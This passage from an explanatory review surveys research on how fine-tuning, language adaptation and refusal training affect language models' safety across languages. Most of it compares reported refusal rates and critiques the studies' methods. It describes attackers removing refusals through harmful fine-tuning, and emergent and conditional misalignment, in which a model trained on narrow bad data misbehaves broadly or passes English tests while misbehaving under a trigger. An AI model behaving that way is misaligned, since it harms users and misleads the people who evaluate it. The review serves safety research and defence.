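A different approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains little. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this by filtering the pretraining data, and reports that its models withstood more harmful fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. But if the filter catches a dangerous text in English and misses its translation, a multilingual model might still learn the content.

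Developers of open models rarely report testing them against harmful fine-tuning before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had done so. It also cautions that a model's resistance to thousands of training steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars.

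### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of harmful fine-tuning can spread across subjects as well as languages. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

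Since fine-tuning attacks cross languages so readily, emergent misalignment might too, but there seems to be no published test of this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies between questions in a single evaluation set, so it may well vary between languages too.

Repairing such a model in one language could leave it misaligned in another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model passed the standard tests almost perfectly. But when the questions followed a coding-related instruction that resembled the original training, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were misaligned. If a language can act as a similar trigger, a model repaired in English could pass every English test and still misbehave in the language of the bad examples.

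## Harmless fine-tuning and learning a new language

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Most people fine-tune a model to make it better at an ordinary task, often one that involves a language the original developer covered badly.

### Why a harmless update can affect refusals

Models handle many smaller languages poorly and slowly. For example, Qwen2.5 breaks Amharic into so many small tokens that it needs about three and a half times as many steps as it would with suitable tokens (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024, *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*). A developer can extend the vocabulary with new tokens, continue pretraining on raw text in the language, or fine-tune on sample requests and answers. The choice often depends on the available data. The Aya Dataset,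 a multilingual collection of such samples, has only 472 handmade ones in Burmese, so developers turn to machine translation or raw text.

If the new data contains only harmless requests with helpful answers, it has no examples of refusals, so the training doesn't correct a change that happens to weaken refusals. Poppi and colleagues' results suggest that many of the same weights matter for both harmful and harmless answers, which makes such changes likely.

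On the threshold account of refusal, a small drop in scores can be enough to make a model answer a harmful request it used to refuse. If the threshold is 4, as in the earlier invented example, and training lowers the scores of harmful requests by 1.5, a request that scored 6.4 now scores 4.9, and the model still refuses it. One that scored 5 now scores 3.5, so the model answers it. The model already answered requests that scored 2. It is therefore most likely to stop refusing in languages where it previously refused by only a narrow margin.

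*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The loss can be large even without a change of language. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3 8B two kinds of refusal training, then trained both versions on 7,473 school maths problems. One version's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2%, and the other's from 67.7% to 34.2%. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who chose harmless examples that resembled harmful ones inside the model and found that training on them weakened its safety.

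### The same examples in nine languages

To test how the language of harmless training data affects safety, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on the same material in different languages. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English examples, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and had Gemini translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The models were Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion).

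They used LoRA to train each model in each language three times with one pass through the examples and three times with three passes, which produced 324 trained models. The six original models and 27 models trained in a milder setting bring the total to 357.

The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Google Translate put the requests into the other eight languages, and native speakers rewrote any that had lost their meaning. Each model received the requests in English and in the language it was trained on. Software translated the answers back into English, and a judge model classified each one as complying or not. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for a single pass through the examples.

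The same 1,000 examples had very different effects:

- Gemma 1B complied much more often after training in any language except Irish, and its compliance rate frequently doubled.
- Gemma 4B hardly changed in English after training in English, and most of the other languages made it refuse slightly more English requests. But it complied more often in the languages of its training. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before.
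- Llama 3B complied more often in English whatever language it trained in. In the language of training, its compliance rose in only four of the nine cases.
- Qwen 0.6B complied less often after training in every language except Chinese.

A developer who adapted Gemma 4B to Portuguese and repeated only the usual English safety test would find the model about as safe as before, or safer, and would miss the fourfold rise that affects Portuguese speakers. With Llama 3B, the English test would show a rise that may not exist in the users' own language.

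Hawkins and colleagues report that in two thirds of cases, training a model in another language raised its compliance in that language more than training it in English raised its compliance in English. But they compare ratios, and models usually started with lower compliance rates outside English, so the same percentage-point increase produces a larger ratio. Gemma 1B went from 16.6% to 42.0% when trained and tested in Hindi, and from 30.2% to 65.5% when trained and tested in English. The ratio was larger in Hindi (2.5 against 2.2), but the increase in percentage points was larger in English (35 against 25). The two-thirds figure is therefore better evidence that the damage varies than that it is greater in other languages.

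### Ability scores and the inside of the model

Hawkins and colleagues gave every model a short general-knowledge exam and found no consistent link between changes in safety and changes in general ability, so a developer could not have relied on the exam scores to detect a change in safety. Compliance with harmful requests rose along with exam scores in Gemma 1B, rose while scores fell in Llama 1B, and fell in other models whose scores held steady or improved. Gemma 1B also answered harmless requests about as often as before, so its increased compliance with harmful ones was not part of a general increase in answering requests.

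Qwen 0.6B differed in becoming less willing to answer harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The researchers suspect that it was losing the ability to answer at all, so the fall in its compliance with Hindi requests from 42.3% to 4.8% may not mean it became safer, even though a safety test would score it as a large improvement. When they increased the training to five passes, compliance frequently dropped to zero across the models, apparently because they had stopped working.

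Conversely, a model that writes better Portuguese after training may give more answers that a judge can recognise as helpful, even if its tendency to help hasn't changed. Hawkins and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also report some evidence against it. When they tested how well each model predicted ordinary text in its training language, only the Irish results changed consistently. Irish also had by far the worst training data, with 17% of the sampled translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

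In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the language of training rose more for high-resource languages than for low-resource ones (correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). None of the other ten correlations was statistically significant, so the pattern may be peculiar to very small models. It does fit the threshold account, since a model has more refusals to lose in the languages it was trained to refuse in.

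Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training moved the direction inside each model that separates harmful from harmless requests. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance with English requests least. Small movements were associated with more compliance in the Llama models and more refusal in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that each kind of model defaults to either complying or refusing when training leaves it uncertain. This is a guess based on correlations across nine languages. As in Oppong and colleagues' work, the harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which weakens the evidence.

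### A milder setting and larger models

The training in the main experiment was unusually strong. LoRA adds a learned adjustment to the original weights:

new weight = original weight + (α ÷ r) × learned adjustment

The developer chooses the multiplier α ÷ r. Hawkins and colleagues mostly used 8, so that training on only 1,000 examples would change the models enough, then repeated part of the experiment with 2. The table shows compliance rates, in order, before training, after the milder training (multiplier 2) and after the main training (multiplier 8).

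| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% / 44.1% / 65.5% | Same |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% / 36.8% / 72.0% | 17.7% / 42.5% / 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% / 44.8% / 76.8% | 16.6% / 43.3% / 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% / 35.0% / 38.4% | Same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% / 42.1% / 49.5% | 13.2% / 25.9% / 25.8% |
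| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% / 43.0% / 50.5% | 23.0% / 25.3% / 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% / 66.8% / 69.8% | Same |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% / 68.6% / 72.5% | 65.7% / 47.9% / 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% / 46.0% / 36.5% | 42.3% / 12.6% / 4.8% |

Llama trained in English moved by only half a point in the milder setting, which contradicts their conclusion that every model drifted significantly there too. On Gemma, the milder setting cut the rise in compliance with English requests from 35–47 points to 7–15, but it did much less to limit the rise in the language used for training. After mild training in Portuguese, Gemma's compliance rose by 7 points on English requests and 25 points on Portuguese ones, so retesting it in English would still have missed most of the damage.

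All the models in the main experiment are small enough to run on a phone or laptop. A smaller test used the milder setting on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After training, the Qwen models again refused more, and Llama 3.1 8B again complied more with English requests. This time, English examples raised Llama's compliance more than Hindi ones did, so the extra damage from other languages may not carry over to larger models.

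*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) provides better evidence at that size. To get adapted models for testing a repair, Shin and Hwang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in each of four languages. They then sent the models the MultiJail requests in the same language. The table gives the rates of unsafe answers before and after training, as graded by each of two judges.

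| Language | Llama, first judge | Llama, second judge | Qwen, first judge | Qwen, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% → 57.9% | 36.1% → 54.8% | 10.7% → 44.6% | 11.0% → 40.1% |
| Bengali | 42.8% → 50.0% | 36.6% → 36.9% | 32.0% → 36.8% | 17.0% → 20.1% |
| Swahili | 55.9% → 58.5% | 14.7% → 17.8% | 72.9% → 73.4% | 27.2% → 27.9% |
| Telugu | 47.4% → 49.3% | 42.8% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 52.8% | 33.5% → 41.2% |

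On average, adaptation raised the rate of unsafe answers by 5 to 11 points, but Korean accounts for most of that rise. The average rise across the other three languages was only 1 to 4 points. Korean is the best supported of the four, and Qwen's unsafe rate before adaptation was by far the lowest in Korean, so the model had the most refusals to lose in that language.

Differences in training could also have contributed. On Llama, Shin and Hwang used a learning rate for Korean that was at least six times as high as for the other languages, and the instructions came from different datasets. But on Qwen, Korean had the same learning rate as Bengali and Telugu and still stood out. The two judges' ratings agree closely for Korean but hardly at all for Swahili. The first judge rated about three to four times as many Swahili answers unsafe as the second, so the small changes in Swahili are almost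 impossible to interpret.

Shin and Hwang did not train a comparison model on ordinary English instructions, but an older experiment, *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), included English data. LoRA-style fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers on one test from about 1.5% to 29.7% with computer code, 19.5% with English, 19.2% with Chinese and 6.2% with Hindi. In that experiment, the language of the data mattered less than whether the model was fine-tuned at all.

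### Teaching a model a language it has never seen

In the language-learning experiment that Dan and colleagues describe, Upadhayay and Behzadan (*Tongue-Tied*, 2025) used Google Translate to translate a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions into Newari, a language of Nepal that their small Llama 3 model did not recognise. They then trained the model on the translations with LoRA.

Newari shares its script and many words with Hindi and Nepali, so the model might have drawn on its knowledge of those languages. As a control, the researchers created two artificial languages by rewriting text mechanically, which removed the shared vocabulary. They also trained two further models with about a tenth of the data turned into translation pairs between English and the new language. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, in English and in the new language, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

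| Training data | Unsafe answers, English requests | Unsafe answers, new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Newari with translation pairs | 44 | 49 |
| First artificial language | 28 | 65 |
| First artificial language with translation pairs | 42 | 67 |
| Second artificial language | 32 | 59 |

Adding translation pairs increased the number of unsafe answers to English requests by 12 in the Newari experiment and 14 in the other, while the number in the new language barely changed. An uncensored model also rated the unsafe English answers as more harmful when the training had included pairs. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that training only in the new language teaches the model to suppress English, whereas the pairs let it draw on its English knowledge while answering. They report both increases as statistically significant, but a simple comparison of 32 with 44 unsafe answers out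 of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the Newari result is less certain than the other.

The main results lack two important controls: the unsafe rate of the original model and that of a model trained on the same 52,000 instructions in English. Without these, the 28 to 32 unsafe answers in English can't be attributed to the new language, because ordinary English fine-tuning might have produced as many. The comparison between models with and without translation pairs doesn't have this problem and is the strongest part of the experiment.

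The researchers also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT-4o model (the paper is inconsistent about whether it was the full or mini version) on 4,000 harmless examples in a new language. The model then gave unsafe answers to 31 of 100 requests in that language and 7 in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 57 unsafe answers in a new language it had learned only from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The paper's text gives Claude's English figure as 0, but the table gives 100, presumably because two columns were swapped.

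The Claude result suggests that unsafe answers have two different causes. In a new language, they can come from mismatched generalisation, where safety training does not carry over to that language, even if fine-tuning has not weakened the model's existing safeguards. Unsafe answers to English requests increased after translation pairs were added because training weakened the model's existing ability to refuse in English.

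Upadhayay and Behzadan used the logit lens to see where answers turned unsafe. This method converts each layer's activations into the words the model would choose if it stopped there. They asked 51 harmful questions in the new languages and followed the first 100 tokens of each answer through the model's 32 layers. Words in the new language became likely only from about the 25th layer on. In those layers, English words were more probable in safe answers than in unsafe ones. They conclude that the model's safety depends on English and that switching to the new language in the late layers bypasses it.

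But the models trained with translation pairs favoured English more strongly and still gave more unsafe answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that English acts as an anchor. Causation could also run the other way. If a model tends to refuse in English, the language it learned to refuse in, its safe answers will contain more English words even if English did not cause the refusals. Changing the activations and checking how the answers change would help settle this, but the study only observed the activations and answers.

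The unsafe rates also differed considerably between the two sets of questions. In the logit-lens test, the model trained on plain Newari gave unsafe answers to 36 of 51 questions, and the one trained on the first artificial language to only 14. In the main test, the model trained on the artificial language had the higher unsafe rate. The judge saw only the opening of each answer in the logit-lens test, which may explain some of the difference.

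### Continued pretraining on raw text

For many languages, raw text is all a developer has. It lacks requests, answers, refusals and the markers that show a chat model who is speaking. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) measured how training on such text affects the safety of two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model trained almost entirely on English. They continued training on 200 million tokens in each of five languages, then ran a suite of English safety tests in which a higher score means a safer model.

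| Language | 7B, all weights trained | 7B, key weights frozen | 13B, all weights trained | 13B, key weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.1 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Nepali | 77.0 | 84.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 |
| Kyrgyz | 79.1 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
| Amharic | 80.0 | 85.5 | 79.2 | 81.9 |
| Hausa | 80.7 | 85.6 | 65.7 | 79.7 |
| Igbo | 81.6 | 85.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 |

Safety fell in all ten cases when every weight could change. The size of the drop had little to do with how rare the language was. Hausa and Amharic have the same share of Common Crawl, yet the 13-billion-parameter model lost 16 points with Hausa and 3 with Amharic. The average loss was greater for this model than for the 7-billion-parameter one. The amount of text did matter, as the smaller model lost 1.6 points instead of 3.5 when given a tenth of the Igbo text.

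This kind of damage is easier to notice than the kind Hawkins and colleagues found, because ability suffers more than safety. Scores on English chat, instruction-following and maths fell by about a third on average, while safety scores fell by 6% on the smaller model and 10% on the larger. But the safety tests were only in English, so they didn't measure how the adapted models respond to harmful requests in Nepali or Hausa.

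The results in the frozen-weight columns help explain the loss of safety. Before training, the researchers ran 500 English examples through the model and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signals reaching it. They then froze the higher-scoring half of the weights, by whole matrix columns, and trained the rest. Safety scores stayed within about 3 points of the original, and the models learned the new language about as well as when all the weights were trained. This supports the idea that adaptation harms safety by overwriting weights the model was already using.

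Freezing a random half of the weights recovered about 70% of the benefit, so much of the protection comes from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones to freeze. Freezing fails against harmful fine-tuning, but it may work here because raw Igbo text doesn't push the model toward harmful answers through the weights that can still change.

A variant of LoRA also preserved more safety than full training on average, but the smaller model hardly learned the languages with it. Its average score for translating into them was 20.1 before training, 19.9 after training with the variant and 30.7 after full training. Safety results for an adaptation method are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much the model learned.

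Extra pretraining can also make refusals more durable. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one whose pretraining ended with general web text and one whose pretraining ended with text chosen for safety. After the same instruction training, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. After further training on human preferences, the version trained on the safety text kept more of its refusals. The results are not broken down by language, but they imply that two models with equal refusal rates can differ in how well they would withstand adaptation.

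### New vocabulary and merged models

In 2024, Yamaguchi and colleagues added 10,000 tokens for each of seven Asian and African languages to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They continued pretraining on raw text, updating only the parts that handle token input and output and the first two and last two layers. They then blended each layer's weights with those of the original model and restored the original weights for the tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

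Safety scores in the new languages mostly rose, by 1 to 20 points over the original chat models. But the tests measured truthfulness and how much more likely the model was to produce benign sentences than hateful ones. A model can improve on both by understanding the language better. Neither test measures refusals, so the results don't contradict findings elsewhere that models refuse less.

Merging reversed some of the damage from adaptation, raising scores for following English instructions by 13 to 14 points over the unmerged model. But it didn't always improve safety. On the two hate-speech tests, the merged models often scored lower than models adapted by an older method that doesn't blend in the original chat model's layers. The original chat model had the lowest scores on these tests in the new languages, so blending it back in reintroduced some of that weakness.

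## Training and editing models to refuse in more languages

A developer whose model refuses too rarely in some languages can train it further on refusals in those languages, or change selected weights directly. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on translated English safety examples, high-resource languages improved about twice as much as low-resource ones. Newer methods use better examples or draw on the model's behaviour in English.

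### Refusal training in twelve languages

A model can be taught to refuse by training it to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer to the same harmful request. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a dataset of such examples in twelve European languages. They used language models to generate requests in 14 categories of harm, Llama 3.1 70B to generate the refusals, and a version of that model with its refusals disabled to generate the harmful answers. After filtering out doubtful examples, partly with guard models, they had 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests in each language.

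The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. It does not need a separate scoring model, and that model was a weak point in Shen and colleagues' reinforcement learning.

The researchers started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose refusal direction someone had already removed, so most refusals after training would come from that training. They then varied the languages of the training examples. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over six high-resource and six low-resource languages.

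| Model | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Then trained in English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Then trained in the six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Then trained in all except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
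| Then trained in all twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

When trained only on English examples, the 70B model had a harmful rate of 9.1% in the low-resource languages, worse than the original chat model's 4.4% (or 5.3%, from a second set of figures in the paper). Training in all twelve languages lowered the rate to 0.8%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. But the twelve-language dataset was twelve times as large, so some of its advantage may come from the number of examples.

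The 8B results don't support the same conclusion. Averaged over all the languages, the harmful rate was 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training in all twelve. That 3.5% was the highest rate of the four options, although the paper's text describes training in all twelve languages as the best option for both models. English-only training also did best on one of two other safety benchmarks the researchers ran on the 8B model.

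They then trained the 8B model on one language at a time. In 7 of the 11 other languages, English examples made it safer than examples in the language itself. Poor data in those languages doesn't seem to explain this. A reviewer who read samples in English translation judged 93 of 100 supposedly harmful English answers truly dangerous, but only 57 in German and 63 in French. Yet German and French were among the four languages where examples in the language itself worked better.

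The researchers also report better transfer between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Training in either one left the model with a harmful rate of about 2% in the other. Other pairs don't fit this pattern. Training in French left a rate of 13.4% in Italian, a close relative, but 1.4% in Slovenian, a distant one. Training in Latvian left a rate of 18.0% in Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set, while nine of the other training languages left a lower rate there. How well the model already knows the training language may matter more than the language's family, since training in Latvian or Lithuanian generally transferred worst.

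### Replies in the wrong language, and harmless requests

The 8B model became safer but replied less often in the user's language. Before the new training, it replied to 84% of harmful requests in low-resource languages in the same language. This fell to about 50% after English-only training and 70% after training in all twelve languages. The 70B model nearly always replied in the user's language.

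OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the seven ready-made models tested, has the same problem. Its harmful rate was at most 2% in every language. But outside English it replied in the user's language to only 1% to 24% of requests, depending on the language, and mostly gave the same short refusal in English. That refusal withholds the harmful information, but a person who asks about self-harm and can't read English gets no help from it.

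Average scores on a multilingual general-knowledge exam changed by less than half a point after any version of the training. Performance suffered more on a smaller test with 50 everyday writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. In Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, the 70B model trained on all twelve languages wrote more fluently than before (4.2 on average, up from 3.8) but did the tasks less well (2.7, down from 3.9).

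Those scores could mean that the model had started to refuse harmless requests in well-formed sentences, or that it wrote fluent text that didn't address them. The researchers didn't count refusals. There is some reason to suspect that the model refused too often, because the preferred answer in every training example is a refusal and no example teaches it when to help.

### Using English as the standard

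MPO, introduced by Zhao, Hu and colleagues in 2025, also needs a safe and an unsafe answer to each request. Its target for other languages is the model's reward gap in English, which measures how strongly the model favours the safe answer over the unsafe one. If the gap for a request were 5 in English and 1 in Swahili, for example, MPO would train the model to bring the Swahili gap closer to 5. A further term in the training objective is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

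Good answers are expensive to produce in dozens of languages. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, propose a method, MSD, that needs only the requests and their English translations. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Here the student and the teacher are the same model with different prompts:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
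2. The teacher receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
3. One of them writes an answer. In the on-policy version of the method it is the student, and in the off-policy version the teacher.
4. For each token of that answer, both calculate how likely every possible next token is. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

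The training minimises this quantity, averaged over requests and answers:

L = (1 ÷ n) × Σₜ wₜ · D(p_S(· | x, y) ‖ p_T(· | x, x\*, C, y))

- x is the request in the target language, x\* its English version, and C the instruction to reason in English
- y is the part of the answer already written, and n the length of the whole answer in tokens
- p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token
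- wₜ is the weight given to token t
- D measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ

For D, Qin's team use the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p_S × ln(p_S ÷ p_T) over all possible tokens. Suppose the next word can only be "No" or "Sure", and the teacher gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3. Then:

D = 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.03

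If training raises the student's probability of "No" to 0.8, D falls to about 0.04. In this example, the student learns to refuse without anyone writing a refusal in Bengali.

The weight wₜ is large when the teacher is confident about the next token and the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. In the on-policy version, the weighting modestly lowered the failure rate, from 3.3% to 2.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 11.1% to 10.0% on Qwen3 8B.

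### The methods on the same models

Qin and colleagues compared MSD with other methods. They trained on XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested on MultiJail requests in all ten of its languages. The table gives the average share of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe or invalid. The last column gives Llama 3's score on a multilingual general-knowledge exam. Supervised fine-tuning means training a model to imitate written safe answers.

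| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 21.7% | 22.0% | 21.2% | 48.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.6% | 17.1% | 26.0% | 8.5% | 17.7 |
| DPO | 14.1% | 19.5% | 18.7% | 8.4% | 41.5 |
| MPO | 14.9% | 12.4% | 19.7% | 11.8% | 47.9 |
| MSD, off-policy | 10.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 2.9% | 46.6 |
| MSD, on-policy | 5.9% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 48.2 |

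MSD had the lowest failure rates on all four models, and it also helped in languages missing from the training data. On Llama 3, the on-policy version lowered the failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%. It also preserved general knowledge, whereas supervised fine-tuning cut Llama 3's score on it by nearly two thirds.

The measure counts both unsafe and invalid answers as failures, so the share of the improvement due to refusals is unclear. On Qwen3, the off-policy version still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, with unsafe answers to 6.7% and invalid answers to 57.1%. In a published example, the model reasons correctly in English that the request is harmful, then writes Swahili that makes no sense. The original model failed on 94.9% of these requests, but there is no published split between unsafe and invalid answers, so much of the improvement could come from fewer nonsensical answers.

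The size of MSD's lead also depends on which model grades the answers. Qin's team had two other models regrade the answers to a second set of harmful requests. When GPT-4o graded Qwen3's answers, the failure rates were 9.1% with MPO and 6.5% with off-policy MSD. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, they were 5.3% and 4.8%, and the rate was lower still, at 4.6%, for SDRRL, an older method that trains a model on translations of its own English answers. The team also ran the competing methods themselves, and the developers of those methods might have tuned them better.

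The teacher's prompt also works well without any training. Qwen3 failed on 5.7% of MultiJail requests when it received the English version and an instruction to reason in English, a lower rate than after training with either version of MSD. A company that can translate every message accurately could therefore get much of the benefit from a prompt. Wang and colleagues did something similar by telling GPT-3.5 to think in English. Training avoids the need to translate and reason in English every time.

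MSD takes about twice as long as DPO for one pass through the data (3.0 hours compared with 1.6 for Qwen3 on one graphics processor), but it still did better when every method was trained for 30 minutes. It also avoids the cost of generating answers, which Qin's team estimate at $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for methods such as DPO and MPO. But someone must still translate the requests accurately, and the model must already refuse reliably in English. The researchers acknowledge that the teacher may sometimes refuse too much, in which case the student could learn to do the same. The knowledge and maths tests would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused harmless questions about medicines or locks.

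### Editing a few neurons

Liang and colleagues change a model's weights without further training. They first look for safety neurons, units whose activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons made several models' answers safer in other languages too, but it helped less in low-resource languages because they shared fewer safety neurons with English.

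Their method, sparse weight editing, therefore changes the weights leading into the safety neurons. The aim is for a harmful request in another language to activate those neurons as its English version does. They calculate the change ΔW that minimises:

‖X_h ΔW − G‖² + γ‖X_s ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_h holds the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other language, and G is the gap between the activations these requests produce and the English ones. The first term is small when the edit closes that gap. X_s holds the inputs for harmless requests, so the second term keeps the edit from affecting them, and the third term keeps the edit small. The developer chooses γ and λ to weight these terms. A further constraint limits the edit to a few independent patterns of change, so that it doesn't overfit to the small number of examples.

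A single weight illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a harmful request sends a signal of 2 and the neuron's activation is 3 below the English level. Raising the weight by 1.5 closes the gap. If harmless requests also send a signal of 2, and γ is 1 and λ is negligible, the best change is only 0.75, which closes half the gap. The method works best when harmful and harmless requests send different signals, and those signals tended to differ least in the low-resource languages in *Minionese*.

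Liang's team tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests, which they machine-translated from English into seven other languages. They also tested MPO and a combination of the two methods. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for two of the models, calculated from the published counts for six languages, including English.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
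|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Sparse weight editing | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| MPO | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| MPO and sparse weight editing | 6.9% | 1.3% |

Editing alone did better than MPO on both Llama models but worse on all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the lowest average rate on every model except Qwen2.5 1.5B, where MPO alone did slightly better. Maths and general-knowledge scores fell by at most 2.5 points after editing. The researchers didn't measure how often the edited models refused harmless requests.

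This method can't be fairly ranked against MSD because the two teams used different requests, languages and judges. Both teams tested MPO on Qwen2.5 7B, and it lowered the failure rate by nearly three quarters in Liang's test but only about a quarter in Qin's, which shows how much the results depend on the test.

Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations changes the model even less, since the weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues had made models refuse many more requests this way. But when Qin's team applied the method to their four models, each model's average failure rate on MultiJail changed by less than two points, and it rose for three of them.

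Two other approaches reuse safety mechanisms that a model already has. Shin and Hwang swap layers from an English safety model into a model adapted to another language, so the safety training can stay in English. Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose targeting the safety neurons that languages share. Those neurons seem to account for only part of a model's safety outside English, so strengthening them may not restore all of it.

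### Repairs that backfired

In Qin and colleagues' test, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 2's average failure rate from 22.0% to 26.0%. The increase came from two languages that were missing from the training data, Thai (51.4% to 95.9%) and Swahili (32.1% to 94.9%). The model's general-knowledge score also fell, from 32.1 to 24.0, so many of these failures were probably broken answers rather than harmful ones.

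A lower average failure rate can also hide increases in individual languages. On Qwen2.5, MPO lowered the average from 20.3% to 14.9%, but the rate in Javanese doubled, from 15.6% to 31.4%. Javanese was not in the training data, but failures also rose in a language that was. MPO raised Llama 3's failure rate in Bengali from 14.0% to 22.2%.

Sparse weight editing also made models less safe in some cases, though by a smaller amount. Out of 313 answers in Hebrew, the number that were unsafe rose from 109 to 115 on one Llama model and from 39 to 46 on the other. The choice of example requests can do much more damage. When Liang and colleagues left out one of the two sets of examples they normally used to calculate the edit, unsafe answers from the smaller Llama model rose from 28.3% before any edit to 68.6%. Its maths score fell from 18.6 to 0.1.

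Distillation can also weaken safety, particularly when the student learns from finished answers. The title of a 2025 workshop paper that Qin and colleagues cite describes one such failure: *Response-based knowledge distillation for multilingual jailbreak prevention unwittingly compromises safety*. SDRRL also trains on finished answers. It lowered the average failure rate on all four of Qin's models, but on Qwen3 it raised the rate in Javanese from 19.7% to 28.6%.

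Qin's team also gave MSD's teacher a ready-made refusal in place of the English request and the reasoning instruction. Llama 3's failure rate was then 11.6%, compared with 2.0% for the normal version, and its general-knowledge score fell from 48.2 to 18.6. The team suspects that the student learned a shortcut from the supplied refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3's score also fell by about 18 points when the teacher kept only the English request and by about 14 when it kept only the instruction. None of these changes lowered Qwen3's score, so a change that preserves one model's general knowledge may damage another's.

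*Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that interventions meant to improve safety reduced it in some of the 16 languages tested.

### Mixed languages and later fine-tuning

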